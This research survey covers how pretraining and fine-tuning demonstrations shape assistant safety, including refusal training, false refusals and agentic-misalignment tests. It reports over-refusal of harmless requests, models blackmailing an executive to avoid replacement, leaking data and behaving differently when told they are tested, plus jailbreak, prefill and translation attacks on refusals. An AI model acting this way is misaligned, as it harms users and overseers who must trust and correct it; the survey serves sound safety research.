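Recent base models may already have learned some assistant behaviour from the large amount of chatbot text on the web, although most of the evidence for the hypothesis treats base models as untouched by assistant training. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, regard OpenAI's older davinci-002 as relatively free of such text. They say that training on other models' output cannot be ruled out for more recent base models, such as Llama and Mistral, but they did not measure how much there was. If a base model was trained on many ChatGPT answers,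 it may assign high probability to an assistant's phrases for that reason. Some of the behaviour that seems to come from ordinary human text would then come from another company's post-training.

Text about AI can matter as well as text by AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained four models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens each, changing only the material about AI. In two of them, about 1% of the text consisted of synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved either badly or well in high-stakes situations. The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions, one of which involved something like deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. These are the rates at which the models chose the bad action:

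| Pretraining text | Situations covered by the synthetic documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Tice and colleagues next gave all four models the same SFT on the Olmo 3 Instruct data, followed by DPO. With a system prompt to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with ordinary pretraining still chose the bad action 34% of the time in the situations that the documents covered, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI. Adding such documents only in midtraining gave most of the benefit, so a developer would not have to repeat pretraining.

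After post-training, even the model pretrained on text about badly behaved AI chose the bad action less often than the one with ordinary pretraining. Tice and colleagues suggest that clear exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. The questions were multiple-choice, so they did not measure what a model would do as an agent. The safety demonstrations in the SFT data dealt mostly with misuse, such as requests for toxic or dangerous content, while the test dealt with deception and power-seeking. Demonstrations covering those behaviours might have closed more of the gap.

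## How harmless can demonstrations make a model?

Adding a few hundred demonstrations of refusal to an ordinary fine-tuning set can stop a model from helping with most plainly harmful requests. However, it also causes false refusals, in which the model declines harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Much of the research since 2023 has tried to reduce false refusals while still preventing the model from helping with harmful requests.

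### What a harmlessness demonstration contains

The simplest demonstrations pair a harmful request with a plain refusal, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request". Many also give reasons. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) give an example in which a user asks for a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house. The assistant replies that it cannot give information that goes against the law, stresses ethical and legal guidelines, and offers to help with something legal.

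An assistant can also give a safe partial answer. If a user asks which cleaning products release toxic gas when mixed, it can name the combinations to avoid and explain what to do after an accident, without giving quantities that would help someone make the gas on purpose. These answers are harder to write because the author has to decide which details to leave out.

The choice of prompts matters too. In another of Bianchi and colleagues' demonstrations, the assistant declines to list the worst insults. A novelist might have a good reason to want that list, and a model that refuses to give it is following the demonstration. Some false refusals therefore come from the demonstrations themselves, so a better training method would not remove them.

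### The house and the balloon

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned the base model Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary refusals. The resulting model refused to answer both "How do I blow up a house?" and "How do I blow up a balloon?" Its reply to the balloon question was that it could not explain anything that might cause harm or damage, and that balloons should be handled with caution.

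If every training prompt containing "blow up" gets a refusal, the model could learn to refuse whenever those words appear or whenever someone could get hurt. Both rules give the same loss on these examples, so the examples don't favour the right one. *XSTest* (2023), a test suite of harmless prompts that look dangerous, attributes false refusals to this kind of overfitting to particular words and phrases.

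The update rule for fine-tuning shows how a refusal spreads. One training step on a request x with refusal r changes the log-probability of the same refusal after another request, x′, by about

η × ∇log p(r | x′; θ) · ∇log p(r | x; θ)

The dot product is large when training on either request would move the weights in the same direction. Suppose a step raises the log-probability of refusing the house request by 1, which multiplies the probability by about 2.7. If the dot product for the balloon request is 80% as large, the log-probability of refusing it rises by about 0.8, which multiplies the probability by about 2.2.

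Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, measured a similarity of this kind while a model learned to refuse. The similarity between harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes was high and barely changed during training. SFT therefore spread refusals to harmless prompts without teaching the model to tell the two groups apart. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, the probability of refusing even ordinary prompts, such as one about how hurricanes form, reached about 10% partway through training.

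### A few hundred refusals among 20,000 answers

Bianchi and colleagues took 2,000 questions from an Anthropic collection of attempts to provoke harmful answers. They used GPT-3.5 to rewrite the questions as instructions and to write safe responses, mostly refusals, which they reviewed by hand. They then added 100 to 2,000 of these pairs to 20,000 Alpaca examples and fine-tuned two LLaMA models and a Falcon model on the combined data.

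Without any safety examples in its training set, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness scores began to fall with only 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000, between 2% and 5% of the training set, reduced them substantially. Adding safety examples did not reduce general ability. ChatGPT preferred the model's answers to those of text-davinci-003 30% of the time without safety examples and 33% with 2,000, a difference within the margin of error.

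However, the model trained with 2,000 safety examples responded too cautiously to more than half of 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that their training set contained too few harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones.

Reliance on wording also caused the opposite error. Models trained to refuse malicious questions, such as how to break into a house, were more likely to comply with malicious instructions than models trained to refuse such instructions. The refusals did not fully carry over to instructions with the same purpose, such as a request for a burglary guide.

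Olmo 3's much larger fine-tuning set has a similar share of safety prompts. Developers can also shift the balance without changing the data. In the version of the loss given by *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), a number α between 0 and 1 sets the weight on each part:

L = α × (loss on refusals of harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on answers to harmless requests)

A higher α puts more emphasis on safety but may make the model less useful. It also doesn't help the model learn which feature of a harmful prompt to react to.

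### Leaving out "I'm sorry"

Kim and Kim tested whether the form of a refusal affects how broadly a model learns to refuse. They fine-tuned four base models, with 7 to 9 billion weights, on 1,024 Alpaca examples and 256 safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues' set. They had a larger Llama model rewrite the safety responses in several ways but kept the prompts the same. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B complied with two sets of harmful requests and two sets of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

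| Safety responses in training | AdvBench (harmful) | MaliciousInstruct (harmful) | XSTest (harmless) | OKTest (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, then reasons | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| Refusal only | 3% | 2% | 48% | 44% |
| Reasons only | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
| Reasons in general terms | 3% | 2% | 66% | 60% |
| Reasons that name the act | 4% | 5% | 80% | 72% |

A response can decline a request by giving reasons against it, without a refusal sentence. When asked how to blow up a house, the model trained on reasons alone responded that it was illegal and dangerous and could cause loss of life, and included a suggestion to get professional help for problems with the home. When asked how to blow up a balloon, it gave instructions. Reasons worked best when they named the act, as in "counterfeiting money is illegal" rather than "this kind of behavior is illegal."

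The opening words of a refusal seem to cause much of the over-refusal. Moving the refusal sentence to the end of the response raised compliance with XSTest prompts from 39% to 60%. An opening such as "I'm sorry" can follow any harmful request, so the model can learn to produce it from a single alarming word, whereas an explanation usually has to start with something about the request. Even a harmless fixed opening reduced compliance, which fell from 71% to 44% when Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every explanation. The phrase probably became a marker for the safety examples, just as "I'm sorry" had. Using 15 differently worded refusals instead of one gave 55% compliance.

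In a further experiment, Kim and Kim added the refusal sentence only to training responses whose prompts contained a chosen word. With "shoot" as the word, compliance with harmless prompts about shooting fell from 88% to 72%, while compliance with those about drugs or stealing stayed the same. Choosing "steal", "drug" or "kill" lowered compliance for that word by 6 to 12 percentage points. The results for prompts about money were less clear, because compliance with them fell whichever word was chosen.

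Examples in a prompt behave the same way. Kim and Kim added two safety examples to URIAL's three and gave the prompt to the base Llama model. The model complied with 81% of XSTest prompts when the added examples contained only reasons, and with 52% when they also contained a refusal sentence.

Removing the refusal sentence made Mistral 7B more compliant with both look-alikes and harmful requests. With reasons that name the act, it complied with about 84% of the look-alikes, up from about half, and its compliance with harmful requests rose from at most 1% to 6% on one set and 8% on the other. Kim and Kim describe the safety of models trained on reasons alone as comparable. A developer might accept such a rise for requests about petty fraud but not for requests about weapons.

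### Separating the look-alikes first

A common remedy for false refusals is to train on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, paired with ordinary answers. CoCoNot, a dataset that includes such examples, supplies 10,957 of Olmo 3's safety prompts, according to the breakdown that Tice and colleagues reproduce.

Lu and colleagues compared this remedy with an extra stage of training before SFT. The stage uses 250 harmless prompts from XSTest and 500 harmful ones. A contrastive loss pulls together the model's internal representations of prompts from the same group and pushes apart those of prompts from different groups, giving the most weight to the pairs that are hardest to separate. They applied the loss at a middle layer and froze the layers above it. They then fine-tuned the model as usual on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 safe responses written by GPT-4o.

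The look-alikes in this table come from OR-Bench, a separate set of 1,319 prompts.

| Base model | Training | Look-alikes answered | Safe responses to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | SFT | 72% | 72% |
| | SFT with look-alikes added | 69% | 77% |
| | Contrastive stage, then SFT | 83% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | SFT | 34% | 95% |
| | SFT with look-alikes added | 53% | 95% |
| | Contrastive stage, then SFT | 71% | 94% |
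| Llama 3 8B | SFT | 59% | 93% |
| | SFT with look-alikes added | 59% | 91% |
| | Contrastive stage, then SFT | 85% | 91% |

Adding look-alikes to the SFT data helped only the larger Qwen model, while the contrastive stage helped all three models and reduced safety little or not at all. However, the contrastive stage weakened Llama 3 8B in other ways. Llama's accuracy on one set of science questions fell from 45% to 39%, and GPT-4o-mini picked its answers over those of the ordinary fine-tuned model only 46% of the time.

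The OR-Bench scores also need caution. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) used a judge model to check OR-Bench prompts, and it classified about 20% as actually harmful. If that holds for the prompts that Lu and colleagues used, a model that answers 85% of them is probably answering some that it should decline. Lu and colleagues also detected refusals by searching for typical phrases, which would miss a response that declines only by giving reasons.

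### Disguised and translated requests

A model that rarely complies with plain harmful requests may still comply with disguised ones much more often. Kim and Kim also tried four sets of harmful prompts that included jailbreaks, which are requests phrased to get around a model's refusals. After ordinary safety training, Llama 3.1 8B complied with about 2% of the plain requests but an average of 21% of the prompts in these sets. Training on reasons alone gave almost the same rate, 20%.

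*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* describes one countermeasure, prefilled SFT, in which the demonstrated response opens with a few agreeable words and then turns into a refusal. Ordinary refusals never show the model how to recover after it has written "Sure, here is", which helps an attacker who can get it to start that way. The prefilled demonstrations teach that recovery, much as DAgger does.

Translating a harmful request can also get around refusals that a model learned mainly in English. In tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct gave no unsafe answers to 200 harmful requests in English, but it gave unsafe answers to 13.7% of the versions translated into other languages. Llama 3.3 70B, however, did worse in English.

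Collecting multilingual safety data is difficult because models often refuse to translate harmful requests. Neuwinger and colleagues avoided these refusals by translating templates instead. A language model replaces the harmful words in an English prompt with labelled gaps, such as one for an illicit substance, which leaves a sentence harmless enough to translate. The model then fills the gaps in the new language with harmful terms, harmless terms, or people and events from the local culture. Other models check the results.

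The method turned 2,500 English prompts into about 1.8 million training prompts in 44 languages. These include 186,639 that look harmful but are harmless, which the assistant should answer fully, and 20,528 that call for a safe partial answer. Human raters agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones, so some apparent false refusals in the tests may be reasonable.

Neuwinger and colleagues fine-tuned three models on refusals and ordinary answers to these prompts, together with general instruction data, then applied DPO to pairs of the models' own responses. They started from the base version of Apertus, an open Swiss model, while the other two models had already been trained as assistants.

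| Model | Unsafe answers | False refusals | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B, official assistant | 10.3% | 10.3% | 63.3% |
| Apertus 8B base, SFT | 3.3% | 13.5% | 45.2% |
| Apertus 8B base, SFT and DPO | 1.5% | 7.7% | 46.9% |
| Olmo 3 7B, official assistant | 21.5% | 2.7% | 83.0% |
| With further SFT | 4.3% | 28.4% | 75.6% |
| With further SFT and DPO | 2.9% | 19.8% | 76.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, official assistant | 15.9% | 4.5% | 84.0% |
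| With further SFT | 1.7% | 14.1% | 67.9% |
| With further SFT and DPO | 2.0% | 5.3% | 68.5% |

Safety improved almost as much in languages missing from the training data. But SFT made Olmo 3 refuse ten times as many harmless requests, even though the training set included answers to requests that only look harmful. DPO reduced false refusals in all three models, probably because its preference pairs can mark a refusal as the worse response. Neuwinger and colleagues say the loss in mathematics may be due to the quality of the general instruction data.

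### Is harmlessness easier to copy than helpfulness?

Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, had GPT-4 write demonstrations for two kinds of prompt, one about avoiding harm and one about being helpful. They trained small models on the demonstrations with SFT and scored the models' responses with public reward models. The fine-tuned models scored higher than GPT-4's demonstrations on the harmlessness task but lower on the helpfulness task.

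One possible explanation for the difference is that good answers to open questions vary far more than good refusals. If there are only a few ways to decline, a small model can learn them all.

In another experiment that supports this, they drew many responses from each fine-tuned model and picked the best with a reward model trained without human preferences. GPT-4 preferred the chosen response to the ordinary SFT response 93% of the time for helpfulness and 68% for harmlessness, so SFT had left more room for improvement on the helpfulness task.

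The comparison has several weaknesses. The harmlessness experiment used GPT-2 and the helpfulness one used Gemma 2B, a more advanced model, so the task was not the only difference. Variety also cannot explain why a student outperforms its teacher, since a student that copied its teacher perfectly would only match it. A more likely reason is that GPT-4's content filter blocked some responses, which left Sun and van der Schaar with demonstrations for only 25,600 of 42,500 harmlessness prompts, compared with 42,700 of 43,800 helpfulness prompts. GPT-4 also declined to respond to some of the harmful test prompts. Finally, the test consisted of harmful requests, so it could not penalise a model for refusing harmless ones.

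Kim and Kim's results suggest that refusal is easy to learn because the decision to decline varies little, even when the wording varies. When they replaced one refusal sentence with 15, the model complied with no more harmful requests than before. This fits Askell and colleagues' finding that imitation does about as well as preference modelling when answers are simply right or wrong. Deciding when to decline is harder to learn, as the balloon example shows, because the model must judge what each request is for.

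### Gemini with fine-tuning alone

Experiments on small models don't show whether SFT can account for the safety of a leading assistant, which is also trained with reinforcement learning. In 2026, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind tested this with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The team applied SFT with Gemini's own data to versions that had only been pretrained, then compared the results with the production models.

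The tests covered unsafe responses to harmful prompts and refusals of harmless prompts that look harmful. They also included dilemmas in which one choice was misaligned, a programming task the model could cheat on, and 50,000 anonymised prompts from users of a free service. The SFT-only and production models scored very similarly across the tests.

The team had not expected this result. It concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pretraining and SFT together, and it now plans to work on safety at the SFT stage. It also warned that the result might not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

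The experiment does not separate the effect of SFT from that of pretraining, which Tice and colleagues found can also shape such behaviour. It also does not show that preference training is unnecessary. If a preference-trained assistant wrote some of the SFT responses, training on them could pass on what that assistant had learned.

### Olmo 3 before and after fine-tuning

Olmo 3's developers released the model from each training stage, so a similar check is possible in another model family. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) gave the 7-billion-parameter versions 440 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate. A Claude model judged whether each final answer was unsafe.

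| Olmo 3 7B version | SORRY-Bench, unsafe | AILuminate, unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

SFT produced nearly all of the improvement. DPO then raised the unsafe rate in both branches, and the final Instruct model gave twice as many unsafe answers on AILuminate as it had after SFT. Later training therefore mattered more for Olmo 3 than it apparently did for Gemini. When reinforcement learning was applied to the base model without SFT, the unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench ranged from 10.3% after training on instruction following to 55.7% after training on general chat.

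Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, measured refusals as well as harmful answers. They gave the base and final Instruct versions the same 20 requests, presented as part of a safety evaluation, as messages from a live user, or on their own.

| Introduction | Base, refusals | Instruct, refusals | Base, harmful answers | Instruct, harmful answers |
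|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 25.7% | 59.3% | 26.1% | 3.6% |
| Live user | 36.4% | 55.0% | 20.4% | 7.1% |
| Standalone | 25.7% | 47.5% | 19.6% | 6.4% |

The 20 requests include harmless ones, such as summarising *Pride and Prejudice*, so a perfect assistant would not refuse them all. The judge also counted empty replies as refusals, and about half of the Instruct model's replies to the more harmful requests were empty. The fall in harmful answers is therefore better evidence than the rise in refusals. DPO and reinforcement learning contributed to that fall as well as SFT, although Latif and colleagues' results suggest that SFT caused most of it.

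Post-training also changed how the model reacted to the introductions. The base model refused most often when the request was introduced as coming from a live user, and the Instruct model when it was introduced as part of a safety evaluation. With only 20 requests, this is weak evidence, and the other four assistants Burnat and Davidson tested refused more often with live users. But telling a model like Olmo 3 Instruct that it is being tested may make it look more harmless than it is in ordinary use.

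## Do models learn the reasons behind the demonstrations?

A demonstration shows how an assistant should act, but many principles could lead to the same act. Models usually generalise good behaviour to new situations better when the training data also explain it. It is less certain how much of this benefit depends on the explanation's meaning. In one small experiment, an apparently irrelevant sentence produced more than half the benefit of a relevant one.

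### One set of examples fits many rules

Suppose every safety demonstration in a training set shows an assistant declining to help someone break into a network. The model could learn to protect people's privacy, to obey the law, or to refuse whenever a prompt contains the word "hack". All three rules fit the training prompts equally well. Researchers call this problem underspecification, and it also caused the refusal to explain how to blow up a balloon.

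The problem is older than chatbots. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run right. A program for diagnosing pneumonia similarly learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray.

Bayes' rule gives a rough picture of what more demonstrations can settle. For two rules, A and B, and a set of demonstrations D,

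p(A | D) / p(B | D) = [p(A) / p(B)] × [p(D | A) / p(D | B)]

If both rules fit the demonstrations equally well, the last ratio is 1, and the odds between the rules stay the same as before training, no matter how many demonstrations of the same kind are added. A developer can shift the odds beforehand by training the model on text that connects the behaviour with the intended rule, or can write demonstrations that fit the intended rule better than the other. For example, a refusal that mentions the neighbour's privacy is more likely under a rule about privacy than under a rule about the word "hack".

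### Cream cheese, Brie and two explanations

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried to make the model more likely to learn the reasons behind the demonstrations. Before SFT, they trained the base model on many synthetic documents discussing a model specification, which states how a model should behave and why.

In a deliberately trivial test, they wrote two specifications with the same preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. One explained the preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other by a liking for American things. They trained a separate copy of the base model Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

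The first copy went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The fine-tuning data covered none of these subjects. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned models on general instructions instead of the cheese conversations. These models showed the values from their documents less strongly, so the demonstrations also contributed to the result.

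Since both copies had the same demonstrations, the difference between them must come from the documents. But the documents stated each value outright, so the experiment shows that a model can connect demonstrations with an explanation it was given in advance, not that it can work out the explanation from the demonstrations.

### A test in which an agent can blackmail

Developers need to know whether an assistant that behaves well in conversation also behaves well when it can act alone. A common test comes from Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025). The model plays Alex, an agent that handles a fictional company's email and can send messages without approval. Its system prompt gives it a harmless goal, such as serving American interests. The emails show that the company is moving to a more global strategy, that an executive named Kyle will replace Alex with another model that afternoon,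 and that Kyle is having an affair.

Nobody tells the model to threaten Kyle, but the emails rule out most of the alternatives. Other employees have already tried to change Kyle's mind, the chief executive can't be reached, and Kyle's likely successors hold the same views. In other versions, the model can leak defence blueprints to a competitor or take an action that leads to someone's death.

Anthropic ran the blackmail scenario 100 times with each of 16 models. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and GPT-4o in 15%. Either the threat of replacement or the conflict over goals was enough to cause misconduct in some models, and Anthropic saw no misconduct when neither was present.

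These rates are a poor estimate of how often an agent would blackmail someone in ordinary use. Models generally preferred ethical options when they had them, and Anthropic knew of no real case when it published the test. Claude also misbehaved less when it said it was in a test. The scenario is useful for studying training data because it is so unlike the conversations in most fine-tuning sets. A model that has only learned how to respond to harmful requests from users has no example to copy.

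### Good conduct with and without ethical reasoning

Nearly all of the alignment data Anthropic used to train the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations without tools. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude that this left a gap, and that the models in the blackmail scenario fell back on what they had learned in pretraining about AI in dramatic stories. In a related scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude.

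Researchers first tried training on situations similar to those in the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of honeypots, scenarios that offer an agent an unethical way to reach its goal. A judge model selected about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not take the unethical option. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on these transcripts lowered its average rate of misconduct, which covers blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, only from 22% to 15%.

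Kutasov and colleagues then had the model write new responses to the honeypots under an added system prompt, and removed that prompt before training. In the most effective prompt, they told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. Training on the responses written under that prompt reduced misconduct to about 3%.

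The assistant behaves properly in both sets of responses, but its explanations differ. In one response written without the added prompt, a ship-repair assistant dwells on the dangers of a rival system before briefly rejecting sabotage. In a response written with the prompt, another assistant agrees that its performance measure is unfair, says that altering the figures would be falsification, and plans to object through proper channels.

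Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, claims in its heading for this comparison that reasons matter more than actions. The experiment doesn't fully separate the two, because the model wrote the second set of responses from scratch. Those responses may also differ in what the assistant does, such as how often it openly objects.

In a third dataset, the user faces the dilemma instead of the assistant. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to affect more than 10% of the network without human approval, because recent attacks moved faster than the staff could respond. The assistant declines to name a figure because it thinks operators, company leaders and perhaps regulators should make that decision. It asks what caused an earlier automated response to cut power to 47,000 customers, and suggests speeding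 up approvals and allowing automatic action only where the effects are small and reversible.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0 | 22% |
| Honeypots, good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, good conduct with ethical reasoning | 29 million | 3% |
| The same kind of data, larger set | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

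Training on the advice data worked as well as training on the largest honeypot set and used about one twenty-eighth as many tokens, even though the assistant in the advice data never uses a tool or faces a threat. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment of misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on the honeypots and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A model can therefore get a low misconduct score on a test just because its training data resembled the test.

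Training on advice about dilemmas was not enough by itself. To make the dataset, Claude drafted an answer with instructions to follow Anthropic's constitution, then reread the whole exchange alongside the relevant section and rewrote the answer. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewrite, the misconduct rate was 19%, barely below the rate without any training. When they instead left out a similar revision of the users' questions, the rate rose only to 2%, an increase within the margin of error. The quality of the answers clearly mattered, but the rewrite may have improved the recommendations as well as the reasons for them, so this result doesn't show which improvement mattered.

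According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the agentic misalignment evaluation. Anthropic has since described other failures in new simulated settings, including agents that altered records or hid a code change.

### Documents and stories about Claude's values

Kutasov and colleagues also taught the constitution more directly. They trained base models on synthetic blog posts, podcast transcripts, academic papers and other documents that discuss it, and on stories about AI characters who act in line with it. They then fine-tuned the models on general conversations. When the set of synthetic documents was large and emphasised the stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. These rates come from a different model and a single scenario, so they aren't comparable with the 22% for Claude Sonnet 4.

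Many of the stories describe an AI in an ordinary difficult conversation and narrate how it handles criticism or sets a boundary. Adding about 12,000 such stories, which were not about blackmail, reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the emphasis on healthy psychology was necessary, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AI would have worked.

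One experiment tested whether the document format helps by comparing training on documents with training on the same information rewritten as user questions and assistant answers. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values. One explanation is that models usually learn facts from documents, whereas an assistant that confidently states unfamiliar facts in a conversation may resemble one that makes things up.

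In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) found a larger gap when they taught a value, compassion for animals. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and scored its answers to 26 questions. The model scored 77% when trained on about 3,000 documents and 40% when trained on questions and answers with similar content. But the documents supplied 5.12 million tokens of training and the answers only 0.19 million, so much of the gap may come from the amount of training.

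A model can also learn the constitution as facts about someone else. Kutasov and colleagues' models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. This difference remained when the fine-tuning data included good answers about values, and it appeared even in Claude Opus 4.5.

### A specification before the demonstrations

Li and colleagues also tested their combination of documents and demonstrations on agentic misalignment. Their specification explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the ends justify the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Each demonstration was a single question and answer, with no tools and no threat of replacement.

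| Training | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 68% | 54% |
| SFT with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then SFT | 5% | 7% |

The SFT baseline was modelled on the first stage of OpenAI's deliberative alignment. Training on the documents and then doing SFT on only the answers also beat this baseline. Training on just the documents or just the demonstrations did much worse than the two combined.

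de la Fuente and Conmy retested the Qwen3 models that Li and colleagues released, using two scenarios. Average misconduct was 12.3% after SFT alone and 4.3% when the documents came first. All of the improvement came from one scenario. The rate of smuggling out data fell from 20% to zero, while the rate of murder rose from 4.7% to 8.7%. The model trained on documents had also kept more of its ability to answer difficult science questions, with a score of 56.6% against 46.0%.

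The documents help less when demonstrations are plentiful. Li and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. Training on the documents let Qwen2.5 reach a similar result with about a fortieth as many demonstrations. For Qwen3, the fraction was about a sixtieth when the demonstrations had no written reasoning and about a tenth when they did. But with the largest demonstration sets, Qwen3 had almost no misconduct after SFT with reasoning, whether or not it had trained on the documents. Either enough demonstrations with reasoning can replace the documents, or the test had become too easy to show a difference.

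Li and colleagues also compared ways of writing a specification. OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on explicit rules, while Anthropic's constitution relies more on explained values. The researchers wrote three specifications around the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second added the reasons for them, and the third instead added detailed subrules to match the second's length. Both additions reduced misconduct, so more detail helped even without reasons.

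Reasons had a clearer advantage against one kind of error, in which the model reinterprets a safety rule to justify causing harm. Qwen2.5 made this error in 20% of cases with the plain rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. For Qwen3, the rates were 6%, 2% and zero. A rule against leaking data, for instance, is harder to reinterpret this way when the model has also learned whom the rule protects.

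### Answers in a box

De la Fuente and Conmy tested the value of stated reasons on a behaviour that is easy to count. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 150 simple mathematics problems with worked solutions, each ending with the answer in a box. They then asked it for gift ideas, facts, technical help and other things unrelated to mathematics. The intended rule was to box every final answer, but the examples fit equally well with a rule to box only the answers to mathematics problems.

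In some versions, they put one fixed sentence at the start of every solution and left the rest unchanged.

| Sentence before each solution | Other answers in a box |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| Several neutral sentences, tested separately | 21.5% to 24.7% |
| "I always put my full effort into every question" | 44.5% |
| "This is one question from a larger set of problems" | 62.5% |
| A statement that the final answer always goes in a box | 94.5% |

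With the relevant sentence, the behaviour spread almost everywhere. The rate was 97.4% even when the loss skipped the boxed answer, so the model did not need direct training to write the box. De la Fuente and Conmy suggest that the model first writes that it boxes its answers and then continues in a way that fits. Putting the sentence at the start of a model's answer also made a box more likely. In a separate run with a related model, the behaviour still spread when the sentence came later in the solution.

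They can't explain the 62.5%. The sentence about a larger set of problems doesn't mention boxes, yet it produced 62% of the gain that the relevant sentence did. They doubt it is neutral, because it may lead the model to treat a request for gift ideas as an exercise with a formatted answer. Repetition may also have helped. If the model learns to open every answer with the same words, each new answer begins like a training example, which may make the model more likely to add the box. Kim and Kim's fixed opening, "Thank you for asking!", seems to have worked the same way. But most of the neutral sentences had a much smaller effect, so a fixed opening can't explain the whole gain.

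### How much depends on what the explanation says

The boxing result weakens the case for crediting reasons with the whole difference in results between data that includes them and data that doesn't. Adding reasons also changes the length, wording and opening of the responses. To isolate the effect of the reasons, an experiment needs a third set of responses with some other kind of added text. Kutasov and colleagues report no such control for the fall from 15% to 3% that they found.

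The sentence about boxes is also a poor substitute for an ethical reason because, as de la Fuente and Conmy acknowledge, it states a policy without giving any grounds for it. Their animal welfare data came closer to real reasons. In one set of answers, the assistant recommends moving a harmless spider outdoors because the spider may be able to suffer. In a control set, it makes the same recommendation because this is easy and avoids a mess. Models trained on the moral reasons later showed more concern for animals. However, the judge scored how much concern an answer expressed, so a model that had learned to mention suffering could score higher even if its advice had not changed.

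Text can help a model even when its content is wrong for the problem. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (*Beyond Semantics*, 2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes, using examples that gave the steps of a search algorithm before each solution. Models trained with steps from unrelated mazes did about as well, and better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Because these models had never learned ordinary language, the result isn't direct evidence about ethical explanations, but it is a reason for caution about written reasoning in general.

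OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* raises similar doubts about stories in a larger experiment. OpenAI trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 accounts of well-behaved AI and another copy on as many accounts of badly behaved AI, using documents that Tice and colleagues had released. Both copies then had the same training in reasoning, without safety training. On most tests of conduct in conversation, the two scored about the same, and at least as well as a model trained on neither set. On the tests with agents, all three were similar on average. OpenAI suggests that both sets may have helped by making the subject of alignment more prominent, regardless of how the AI in them behaved. Blackmail was an exception. The copy trained on good examples behaved better on that test, as Kutasov and colleagues' results would suggest.

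The cheese experiment is stronger evidence that content matters. Both copies of the model had documents and the same demonstrations, but they learned different values depending on which explanation the documents gave. A general effect of extra text would have shifted both copies in the same direction. Content also made a large difference in the boxing experiment, where the relevant sentence did 32 percentage points better than the best irrelevant one.

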